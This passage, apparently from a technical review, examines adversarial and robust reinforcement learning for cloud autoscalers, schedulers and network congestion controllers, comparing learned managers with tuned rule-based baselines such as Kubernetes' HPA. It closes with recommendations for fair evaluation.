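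The learned manager was much slower to decide than the rules. With six satellites and two programs, it took about 0.96 seconds, roughly 20,000 times as long as the rules, which took about 0.05 milliseconds. With 18 satellites and four programs, the times were 1.08 seconds and 0.12 milliseconds. Elsewhere the paper gives a time of under 110 milliseconds per slot, perhaps because the longer times cover several slots. Either time is fast enough for a manager that makes one decision a minute.

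### Kubernetes agents with a scripted attacker

*Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) describes a game closer to everyday cloud computing. In the paper's system, KARMA, four cooperating agents change the number of replicas of each service. Each agent handles one kind of problem: bottlenecks, crashed replicas, competition for processors and memory, or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with useless traffic. The attacker can change the traffic at the service's entry points and send altered data that makes replicas more likely to crash.

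The defenders' shared reward is the average of five measures, including the share of successful requests and the share of working replicas. The attacker's reward is the negative of this average, so the setup is nominally a zero-sum Markov game.

However, the paper describes no procedure for training the attacker. Its training algorithm optimises only the defenders, and the attacks in the experiments come from Locust, a tool that generates web traffic, and from scripts with random elements. This setup is closer to domain randomisation than to RARL, although the paper credits the results partly to "proactive adversarial learning".

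The agents train in a simulator that the researchers fitted to records from a real cluster. If the records contain the current state and actions, the simulator returns the recorded next state. Otherwise a small neural network predicts it. The researchers then ran the trained agents on the real cluster, which had a single worker machine. The table compares them with the HPA, with an earlier learned autoscaler called AWARE, and with simpler versions of KARMA:

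| Method | Successful requests, all scenarios | Recovery after flood | Availability during flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 64.8% | 80.7 s | 65.6% |
| AWARE | 80.6% | 49.5 s | 83.6% |
| One agent, no fixed role | 72.6% | 60.3 s | 72.4% |
| Several agents, no fixed roles | 87.7% | 43.5 s | 82.0% |
| KARMA, fixed roles | 90.9% | 33.0 s | 90.7% |

The paper's discussion gives AWARE a recovery time of 38.8 seconds, a figure that its own table assigns to another version of KARMA.

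Most of the gain in successful requests came from dividing the work among several agents, which raised the success rate from 72.6% to 87.7%. Giving the agents fixed roles added another three points. Every version was trained with the attacker, so the results can't show whether including it helped. The shared reward doesn't penalize running more replicas, although one agent loses reward when critical services use a lot of processor time and memory. Some of KARMA's lead could therefore come from running more replicas than the other methods.

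The study does offer a rare measurement of the gap between a simulator and a real cluster. Performance on the cluster was 94.9% of performance in the simulator. This is encouraging, but the test covered only scripted problems on one cluster, and it falls short of level 4 because the cluster had no real users. An attacker that learns might widen the gap, because it would gain from any state in which the neural network wrongly predicts a disaster. The defenders would then spend their training on problems that exist only in the simulator.

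### Testing network controllers and retraining them

Researchers have more experience with adversaries that learn in computer networks, especially in congestion control. A congestion controller sets how fast a computer sends data over a connection whose free capacity keeps changing. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast makes data pile up in queues. An application manager similarly has to balance the cost of idle replicas against the time requests spend waiting.

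An adversary can test a finished controller or supply conditions for training one. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing system that generates network conditions in which a given controller performs badly. Tests on 27 controller implementations that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, exposed previously unnoticed bugs in the Linux kernel. Engineers can fix the bugs such a test finds, even though a controller with fixed rules can't learn from it.

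Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, trained an adversary to produce conditions in which a controller did badly even though good performance was possible. They then used these conditions to make learned controllers more robust, both for congestion control and for video streaming, where the controller picks the picture quality of each piece of video.

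Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *GENET*, describe the streaming adversary in more detail. It sets the bandwidth $b_t$ for the next piece of video, and its reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}=\left(R^{*}-R_{\pi}\right)-\left|b_t-b_{t-1}\right|$$

where $R_\pi$ is the learned controller's result and $R^{*}$ is the best possible result. The term in brackets is the regret, so the adversary gains nothing from cutting off the connection completely. The last term penalises abrupt changes. PAIRED needs a third agent to estimate the best result, but a streaming simulator can calculate it from the future bandwidth, although this can take a great deal of computation.

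In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested six congestion controllers and retrained one of them. Their adversary can set the bandwidth anywhere between 1 and 96 megabits per second. At first it jumped between the extremes, which would defeat almost any controller, so the researchers limited the average change per step to 48 megabits per second, about half the range. These conditions are still much rougher than those on a typical connection.

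They also had to change the adversary's goal. When its reward was the negative of the controller's, it sometimes caused a controller to send less, which lowered both utilisation (the share of available bandwidth the controller uses) and queueing delay. It was unclear whether this made the controller perform worse or just struck a different balance between the two. The final adversary tries to lower utilisation and is penalised whenever the queueing delay falls below its normal level. An adversary for an application manager needs a similar condition. If it is rewarded for slow responses alone, it may look successful when the manager is only accepting slower responses to save money.

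Each adversary trained against one controller, and the researchers then replayed its most damaging bandwidth pattern to the other five. Four of the six controllers did worst on a pattern made for a different controller. For example, the utilisation of TCP LP, a rule-based controller, fell to 56% on the pattern made for Canopy, a learned controller, but was 75% on the pattern made for TCP LP itself. An adversary may therefore miss the worst weakness of the controller it trains against, so it is worth also testing each controller on patterns made for others.

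The researchers then retrained Orca, a learned controller, starting from its existing policy. Each time the program picked a bandwidth pattern, it chose an adversarial one with probability $p$. At $p=0.2$, utilisation on the adversarial pattern rose from 85.5% to 91.7%, and the average queueing delay fell from 61.5 to 57.8 milliseconds. On ordinary simulated patterns, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but the delay grew by about half, from 14.2 to 21.0 milliseconds.

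The unretrained controller scores the same on this pattern as it did in the earlier attack, so the test seems to reuse the pattern that defeated it. If retraining also included that pattern, the improvement may be partly memorisation. This is at best a level 1 test. The paper reports no new adversary trained against the retrained controller, and the Go experiments suggest that one might well succeed.

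The choice of $p$ mattered a great deal:

| Share of adversarial patterns, $p$ | Utilisation, random patterns | Utilisation, adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 0.2 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 0.8 | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 1 | 34.2% | 57.2% |

At $p=0.8$ the controller still did well on the adversarial pattern but used only a third of the bandwidth on random ones. When trained on adversarial patterns alone, it did badly on both. The robots similarly failed to learn their task when an adversary attacked too many training steps.

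A share of 0.1 was worse than either 0 or 0.2 on both measures, so the effect is not smooth. Chance probably strongly influenced these results, and the researchers chose 0.2 because it did best in this comparison. The paper also reports two scores for the chosen controller on random patterns, 90.8% in this comparison and 94.7% in its main results. The gain from retraining is plausible, but another training run could easily give a different figure.

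### Choosing conditions by the gap to an existing rule

Xia and colleagues replace the adversary with a search. Their method, Genet, looks for conditions in which the learned controller does worse than an existing rule. For a set of conditions $p$, such as a range of bandwidths and queue lengths, it calculates

$$\text{Gap}(p)=R(\pi_{\text{rule}},p)-R(\pi_{\text{learned}},p)$$

Each $R$ is an average over ten random environments with those conditions. A search procedure tries 15 sets of conditions and picks the one with the largest gap. The controller then trains on the new conditions 30% of the time and on the previous mixture otherwise. After this the search starts again, because the improved controller has different weaknesses.

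The gap to the rule is an easy-to-compute substitute for regret. If the rule does well under some conditions, good performance must be possible there, and the learned controller can probably reach it. Xia and colleagues checked this on 73 sets of conditions for congestion control. The gap to the rule was a better predictor of how much a controller would improve with training than the gap to the best possible result. Under some conditions, the gap to the best result is large because no controller could do well without knowing the future.

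The HPA is an obvious rule for Genet to compare application managers with, but Genet would then overlook situations that the HPA handles as badly as the manager does. Suppose a manager always runs two replicas, while the HPA switches from two to four one interval after a surge starts. In a surge of ten intervals, the manager's cost is 80 and the HPA's is 44, so Genet would add long surges to the training. In a surge of one interval, both have a cost of 8, so Genet would not add short surges, even though a manager with spare replicas would have had a cost of only 4. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the controller with several rules at once.

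On new simulated environments from the full training range, Genet beat ordinary training by 8% to 25% for video streaming, 14% to 24% for congestion control and 15% for load balancing, the part of an application manager's job that assigns each request to a server. These are level 1 results. Ordinary training here meant picking conditions at random, which is in effect domain randomisation.

For streaming and congestion control, the researchers also had bandwidth recordings from real networks, which they divided as follows:

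| Recordings | Task | For training | For testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broadband | Streaming | 85 | 290 |
| Norwegian mobile network | Streaming | 115 | 310 |
| Ethernet | Congestion control | 64 | 112 |
| Mobile networks | Congestion control | 136 | 121 |

When both methods could train on the first group of recordings, Genet did 17% to 18% better than ordinary training on the second. This is still level 1, because both groups come from the same sources. Genet also beat ordinary training in a harder test, where controllers trained only in simulated conditions and then ran on the same test recordings. That test is closer to level 2, because real bandwidth varies in ways the simulator's simple random generator does not reproduce. However, much of the real bandwidth probably lies within the trained range.

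Xia and colleagues also ran Genet's controllers over five real internet paths. This is one of the few level 4 tests of a learned controller in this area. For streaming, Genet scored 3% to 11% higher than the better of two rules on every path. On one path, its congestion controller did worse than the rules because the queue was longer than any in training. The published results on these paths compare Genet only with rules, so they do not show how much its choice of training conditions contributed.

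Xia and colleagues also compared Genet with the adversary of Gilad and colleagues, which they rebuilt from the published description. A streaming controller trained with this adversary did worse than Genet's on simulated conditions. They then kept Genet's search but gave it the adversary's goal of high regret with smooth bandwidth, and this version also did worse than the original Genet. The weaker results therefore seem to come partly from the goal rather than from the use of a learning adversary.

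An example with two sets of artificial bandwidth patterns suggests why. In the first set, the bandwidth changed by small amounts at intervals of up to two seconds, and in the second it changed by larger amounts every 4 to 15 seconds. A partly trained controller had more regret on the first set, but training on that set barely improved its results there and worsened them on the second. Training on the second set improved its results on both.

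This comparison has its own bias, since Xia and colleagues, who developed Genet, built both competitors. They did confirm that their copy of the adversary produced gains similar to those first reported in its original setting. The tests also measured average performance, which Genet aims to improve, and did not test the trained controllers against a new adversary. They say that Genet does not guarantee robustness against one.

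### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In power grids, as in cloud services, one failure can cause others. When a power line shuts down, its load moves to the remaining lines, much as a crashed replica's requests move to the remaining replicas. In 2018 Fischer, Memmen, Veith and Tröschel proposed Adversarial Resilience Learning for such systems. An attacker agent learns to worsen chosen measures of the system's performance, and a defender agent learns to maintain or improve them.

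They presented the method mainly as a way to find unknown weaknesses and reported preliminary experiments on simulated power systems. Learning of a weakness can help a grid operator even if the trained defender never controls a real grid. A cloud service operator could similarly use a learned workload adversary to find surges that the existing autoscaler handles badly. However, these first experiments are weak evidence that a defender trained this way can handle attacks it has never encountered.

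Da Dalt and Perrig (2026) study a network setting where an attacker has a clear motive to send as much data as possible without being detected. Their system detects connections that use too much bandwidth and slows them down, and reinforcement learning tunes its settings. An adversary trained to evade the system exceeded the bandwidth limit by up to 299%. The researchers then trained the detector and the adversary together until the two reached what the paper calls a Nash equilibrium.

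A zero-sum game suits deliberate traffic attacks better than accidental surges, because the defender wants to stop the excess traffic that the attacker wants to send. If the two sides reached an equilibrium during training, a new adversary trained from scratch against the finished detector should do no better than the original adversary.

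## Whether learned managers beat ordinary autoscalers under stress

A manager that withstands its adversary can still be a poor choice if an ordinary autoscaler would have handled the same trouble at lower cost. Khilji and colleagues compared learned managers with simple rules much more broadly than the satellite experiment did, re-testing three widely cited learned systems under stress. None of the three had trained against an adversary, so the results cannot show whether adversarial training works, but they do show how easily a test of it could mislead.

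### Three systems and nine predictions

DeepRM decides which waiting jobs to start on a group of machines. According to the survey *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024), it observes how much of each resource is in use, what the first few waiting jobs need, and how many more jobs are queued behind them. Decima schedules jobs made up of several stages, using information such as the number of tasks left in each stage and how long they should take. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) presents an autoscaler that changes both the number of replicas and the resources each one gets, which makes it the closest of the three systems to an application manager. The autoscaler stores its value estimates in a table and keeps learning while it runs.

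Khilji and colleagues exposed each system to three disturbances that were absent from its training:

- **Late readings.** For DeepRM and the autoscaler, readings arrived 10 seconds late, a delay taken from measurements of Google's cluster software. Decima's simulator has its own scale for delays, and the researchers used the top of its calibrated range.
- **Heavy-tailed workloads.** Most tasks were short, but a few were enormous. In the distribution used for DeepRM and the autoscaler, about one task in 1,000 takes more than 33 times the average. With the usual exponential distribution, this would practically never happen.
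- **Adversarial readings.** For the two neural networks, an attack calculated which small changes to the input would most disturb the output. For the autoscaler, it pushed readings into a neighbouring row of the table.

The first two disturbances affected the learned system and its competitor equally. The third affected only the learned system.

Before the disturbed runs, the researchers recorded nine predictions, one for each system and disturbance. Each stated that the learned system would suffer more than the strongest simple rule supplied with its software. They compared the two on 30 matched runs per case and corrected the statistics for making nine tests at once. The table gives the learned system's lead over the rule, so a negative number means that the rule did better:

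| System and measure | Normal conditions | Late readings | Heavy-tailed workload | Adversarial readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, average slowdown of jobs | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima, average completion time | +3.0% | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Autoscaler, total cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were both for the autoscaler, which was already behind its rule in normal conditions.

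The researchers reject the conclusion that learned systems are tougher than their critics think, partly because of how they scored the predictions. A prediction counted as correct only if the learned system finished behind, even if it had lost more ground. DeepRM's lead shrank slightly under attack, from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction counted as failed because DeepRM was still ahead. The more important reason is that some of the simple rules handled late readings very badly.

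### Why late readings broke the simple rule

Delayed readings can make a scaling rule oscillate even when the load is constant. Suppose the load is 400 requests a second and each replica can serve 100. The rule adds a replica when the utilisation reading is above 70% and removes one when it is below 50%, so with up-to-date readings it would make no changes at six, seven or eight replicas. Suppose instead that it starts with four replicas and its readings are three intervals old. It keeps adding replicas after it has enough, because the readings still reflect the earlier shortage, and stops only at nine. Later it removes too many for the same reason and falls to five. It then swings between five and nine indefinitely.

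The threshold rule supplied with the autoscaler's simulator behaved the same way, but far more severely. With readings 10 seconds late, it swung between the minimum and maximum number of replicas, and the replicas were repeatedly overloaded about threefold. This failure accounts for most of the learned autoscaler's lead of 965 cost units. The rule was still competitive at delays of up to two seconds and failed only at delays of five seconds or more.

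The HPA has safeguards against such swings. As Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, its official documentation, explains, it checks the service every 15 seconds by default and calculates

$$n_{\text{new}}=\left\lceil n\,\frac{u}{u^{*}}\right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the current number of replicas, $u$ is the measured utilisation, $u^{*}$ is the target, and the brackets mean rounding up. Two replicas at 90% with a target of 50% give 3.6, so the HPA asks for four. Several further rules restrain it:

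- It does nothing if the reading is within 10% of the target. At a target of 50%, that covers readings from 45% to 55%.
- It adds replicas at once, but before removing any it looks back over the last five minutes and uses the highest number it calculated in that time.
- If some replicas send no readings, it fills the gaps with values that make the change smaller.

The five-minute window would end the oscillation in the example. The number of replicas would still climb to nine, stay there for 20 checks, then drop to eight and remain there. With a window that long, a reading that is wrongly low for 10 seconds cannot remove a replica.

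Khilji and colleagues therefore wrote a controller that follows the HPA's specification, gave it a target of 50%, and repeated the four autoscaler tests. Under the 10-second delay, this controller did not oscillate, and the learned autoscaler's lead fell from 965 cost units to 23. The learned autoscaler, the workload and the delay were unchanged, so the drop comes entirely from the change of competitor. The HPA-equivalent controller beat the learned autoscaler in the other three conditions, by 31.6 units in normal operation, 52.4 with heavy-tailed workloads and 36.8 under adversarial readings.

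Even the remaining lead of 23 units depends on the controller's settings. The researchers tried targets of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each with and without the five-minute window. Under delay, the learned autoscaler won in only three of these eight combinations, by at most 62 units. It lost in all four combinations with targets of 60% or 70%.

### How the HPA's settings change the result

The HPA's settings matter on real machines too. *ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) ran an online shop made of ten microservices on a small Kubernetes cluster and replayed recorded Wikipedia traffic. With the HPA's target at 50%, 1.00% of requests took longer than half a second, and at 80%, 4.71% did. For a research autoscaler called DAS, the figure was 4.50%. A paper about DAS could therefore have reported that it was slightly better than the HPA or much worse, depending on the HPA's target. Another research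 autoscaler, PBScaler, exceeded the half-second limit on 29.50% of requests despite running many replicas. Neither research autoscaler uses reinforcement learning, and the comparison covers one application and one 36-minute workload.

The controller in *Learning to Remember*, which sets the HPA's target instead of the number of replicas, raises a similar doubt. It kept average latency below 50 milliseconds in 98.8% of intervals, compared with 43.5% for an ordinary HPA. But the ordinary HPA had a fixed target of 50%, while the learned controller chose 30% most of the time. The learned controller also used far more replicas, about 12 on average instead of 1.5. The experiments did not include an HPA fixed at 30%, which an engineer could have set by hand, so it's unclear how much of the gain required learning.

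In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared six reinforcement learning algorithms with an HPA-style rule at a target of 70%. They gave all six the same training budget and network size, and trained each from five random starts. On all six simulated workloads, the rule cost less than every learned manager that kept the service usable. But on workloads with sudden bursts, a manager trained with the algorithm PPO broke the service limits 54% less often than the rule, at 24% higher cost.

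This looks like a real advantage for learning, but a rule with a lower target would also have cost more and broken the limits less often. The study tested only one target, so it doesn't show whether such a rule could have matched PPO at the same cost. The rule also had no tolerance or five-minute window. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, which may have held the learned managers back. The violation counts are hard to interpret because the paper defines a violation as a step in which the service breaks its limits, but reports up to 989 violations in runs of 240 steps.

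Evaluations should therefore compare a learned manager with the HPA at several utilization targets. Suppose the HPA costs 10 and leaves 1% of requests too slow at a target of 50%, and costs 7 and leaves 5% too slow at a target of 80%. A learned manager that costs 8.5 and leaves 3% too slow may be no better than the HPA at a target of about 65%. It is better only if it is faster at the same cost or cheaper at the same speed.

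### Verdicts that change with the details of the test

The size of a disturbance can also decide whether the learned manager wins. At the delay Khilji and colleagues chose for their main test, Decima beat the simple rule it was compared with in all 30 runs. At a quarter of that delay, the rule beat Decima in 24 of 30. Decima won at every other size they tried. They checked how the simulator generated delays and found no fault. Each size used its own random delays, so the results need not follow a smooth curve, but a study that tested only the quarter-size delay would have reached the opposite conclusion.

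The autoscaler's result under delay reversed for a different reason. The published version keeps learning during the test. When the researchers froze it after training, its cost in normal conditions rose from 204.1 to 608.9, and under delay it lost to the same collapsing threshold rule by 233.7 units instead of winning by 965.1. This matters for adversarial training because methods such as RARL usually produce a policy that no longer learns. If a manager keeps learning after training, its good results may come from that later learning rather than from the adversarial training.

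Much of DeepRM's large lead under delay came from a detail of the test software. In 68.6% of the disturbed steps, the software did nothing because DeepRM's competitor had picked a job that could no longer start by the time the late decision took effect. When the researchers changed the software to start the first waiting job that fitted instead, the lead shrank by 63%, though DeepRM still won.

Decima's developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real cluster of 25 machines, but the software they released includes neither that cluster nor the strongest rule from their simulations. Khilji and colleagues could reproduce only a 3.0% lead over a simpler rule. They then wrote another rule, which favours the job with the least work left, and Decima beat it in every condition. They call this new rule stronger, but Decima's lead over it was larger than its lead over the original rule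 in all three disturbed conditions (under delay, for example, 1.8 million compared with 0.7 million). The new rule was probably weaker, so beating it adds little evidence that Decima performs well.

### Changed decisions and unchanged results

The attack on DeepRM's readings changed its preferred action in 69.8% of the states tested, but DeepRM kept almost all of its lead. The attack had milder effects on the other two systems and did not change which side won in either case. It changed the autoscaler's reading of its situation in 20.9% of steps and lowered the probability that Decima would take its intended action from 0.341 to 0.279.

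One possible explanation is that DeepRM usually has several choices that are about equally good, so a changed decision does little harm. The researchers tested this by training versions that chose among fewer waiting jobs. If the explanation were right, the attack should have done more damage with three jobs than with ten, but it didn't, and the cause remains unknown. A version with only one job never learned to schedule well enough to be worth testing.

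The attack may have been too weak. It uses the input that most disturbs the next decision, whereas the learned adversaries that did so much harm to simulated robots were trained to lower the total score. DeepRM's result therefore shows that it can withstand only this kind of attack. It also shows that the share of changed decisions is a poor measure of damage, so a test should measure the effect on the service.

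### What the re-evaluation cannot settle

Khilji and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three systems and that two of them, DeepRM and Decima, had overlapping developers. The simulators model queues and arrivals but leave out competition between programs on the same machine, very short bursts and irregular timing. The researchers argue that these omissions affect claims about absolute performance but not comparisons between two controllers under identical conditions.

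That argument is reliable for the simulator but not for a real service, because effects missing from the simulator may hurt one controller more than the other. In normal conditions, the learned autoscaler changed its configuration about 1,500 times per run, compared with 56 times for the threshold rule. If changes are slower or riskier on real machines than in the simulator, they will hurt the learned autoscaler more. The comparison could also shift in the learned autoscaler's favor if the threshold rule reacts too late to short bursts.

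### A fair test of an adversarially trained manager

These problems suggest that a convincing experiment would compare a manager trained against an adversary to three others: the same learner trained without an adversary, the same learner trained with domain randomisation, and a tuned HPA.

A learner trained without an adversary shows how much ordinary training achieves. If an experiment leaves out this baseline, an adversarially trained manager might beat the HPA because of its learning algorithm, neural network or choice of readings rather than the adversarial training. The KARMA experiments on Kubernetes, for example, did not include such a learner.

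Comparing adversarial training with domain randomisation separates the effect of the adversary's choices from the effect of variety alone, which can be large. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018), the original paper on Decima, trained it without an adversary and tested it on a workload where a job arrived every 45 seconds on average. The average completion time was 104.8 after training only on jobs arriving every 75 seconds and 82.3 after training on a mixture of workloads. The random conditions must cover the same range that the adversary may use, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in range.

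Comparing the adversarially trained manager with the HPA shows whether an operator has any reason to deploy the manager. If it beats both other learners but loses to the HPA, the operator should still keep the HPA, even though the adversary has improved the training. Testers should use the HPA's real stabilising rules and tune its target on different traffic from the final test, to avoid choosing a target that happens to suit the test.

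All three learners also need equal computation, counting the simulated intervals that train only the adversary. If those intervals make up half of the total, the ordinary learner should get twice as many updates as the adversarially trained one. The methods should also get equal tuning, since a method whose developers tried 50 settings has an advantage over one with the default settings. Each method should also train from several random starts. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, some runs of the algorithm TD3 produced working managers while others failed completely.

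The researchers should choose the disturbances in advance, test several sizes of each, and publish every result. This prevents them from reporting only the sizes at which their method wins, and it would expose reversals like Decima's. They should also decide beforehand whether managers may keep learning during the test. Testing each manager both ways would show how much of its robustness it had at the start.

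A list of fixed disturbances can still miss a manager's particular weaknesses, so the test also needs an adversary trained from scratch against each finished manager. The HPA should face one too, because an attacker can exploit its fixed rules. All these adversaries should have the same powers and the same amount of training. The 2026 re-evaluation gave false readings to the learned systems but not to the simple rules. That is a reasonable way to study attacks on a neural network, but someone who has broken into the monitoring software could mislead the HPA as well.

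If the same people design the surges for training and testing, both sets may reflect the same mistaken idea of what a surge looks like. Testing on recorded production traffic guards against this bias. The recordings should come from later dates than the training data, and preferably from other services too. Users in a recording don't react to what happens during the test, whereas users in a real outage retry or give up. The test software therefore has to add retries, and even then a replay doesn't fully reproduce live deployment.

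Results should list cost, latency, failed requests and the number of configuration changes separately. The measure used to score the learned autoscaler weighted broken service limits at 0.90, resources at 0.09 and configuration changes at 0.01, so its 1,500 changes per run barely affected its score. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on configuration changes to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead in normal conditions grew about fivefold. The winner stayed the same in every condition, but an operator whose replicas take minutes to start would want to know how often a manager changes the configuration before choosing one.
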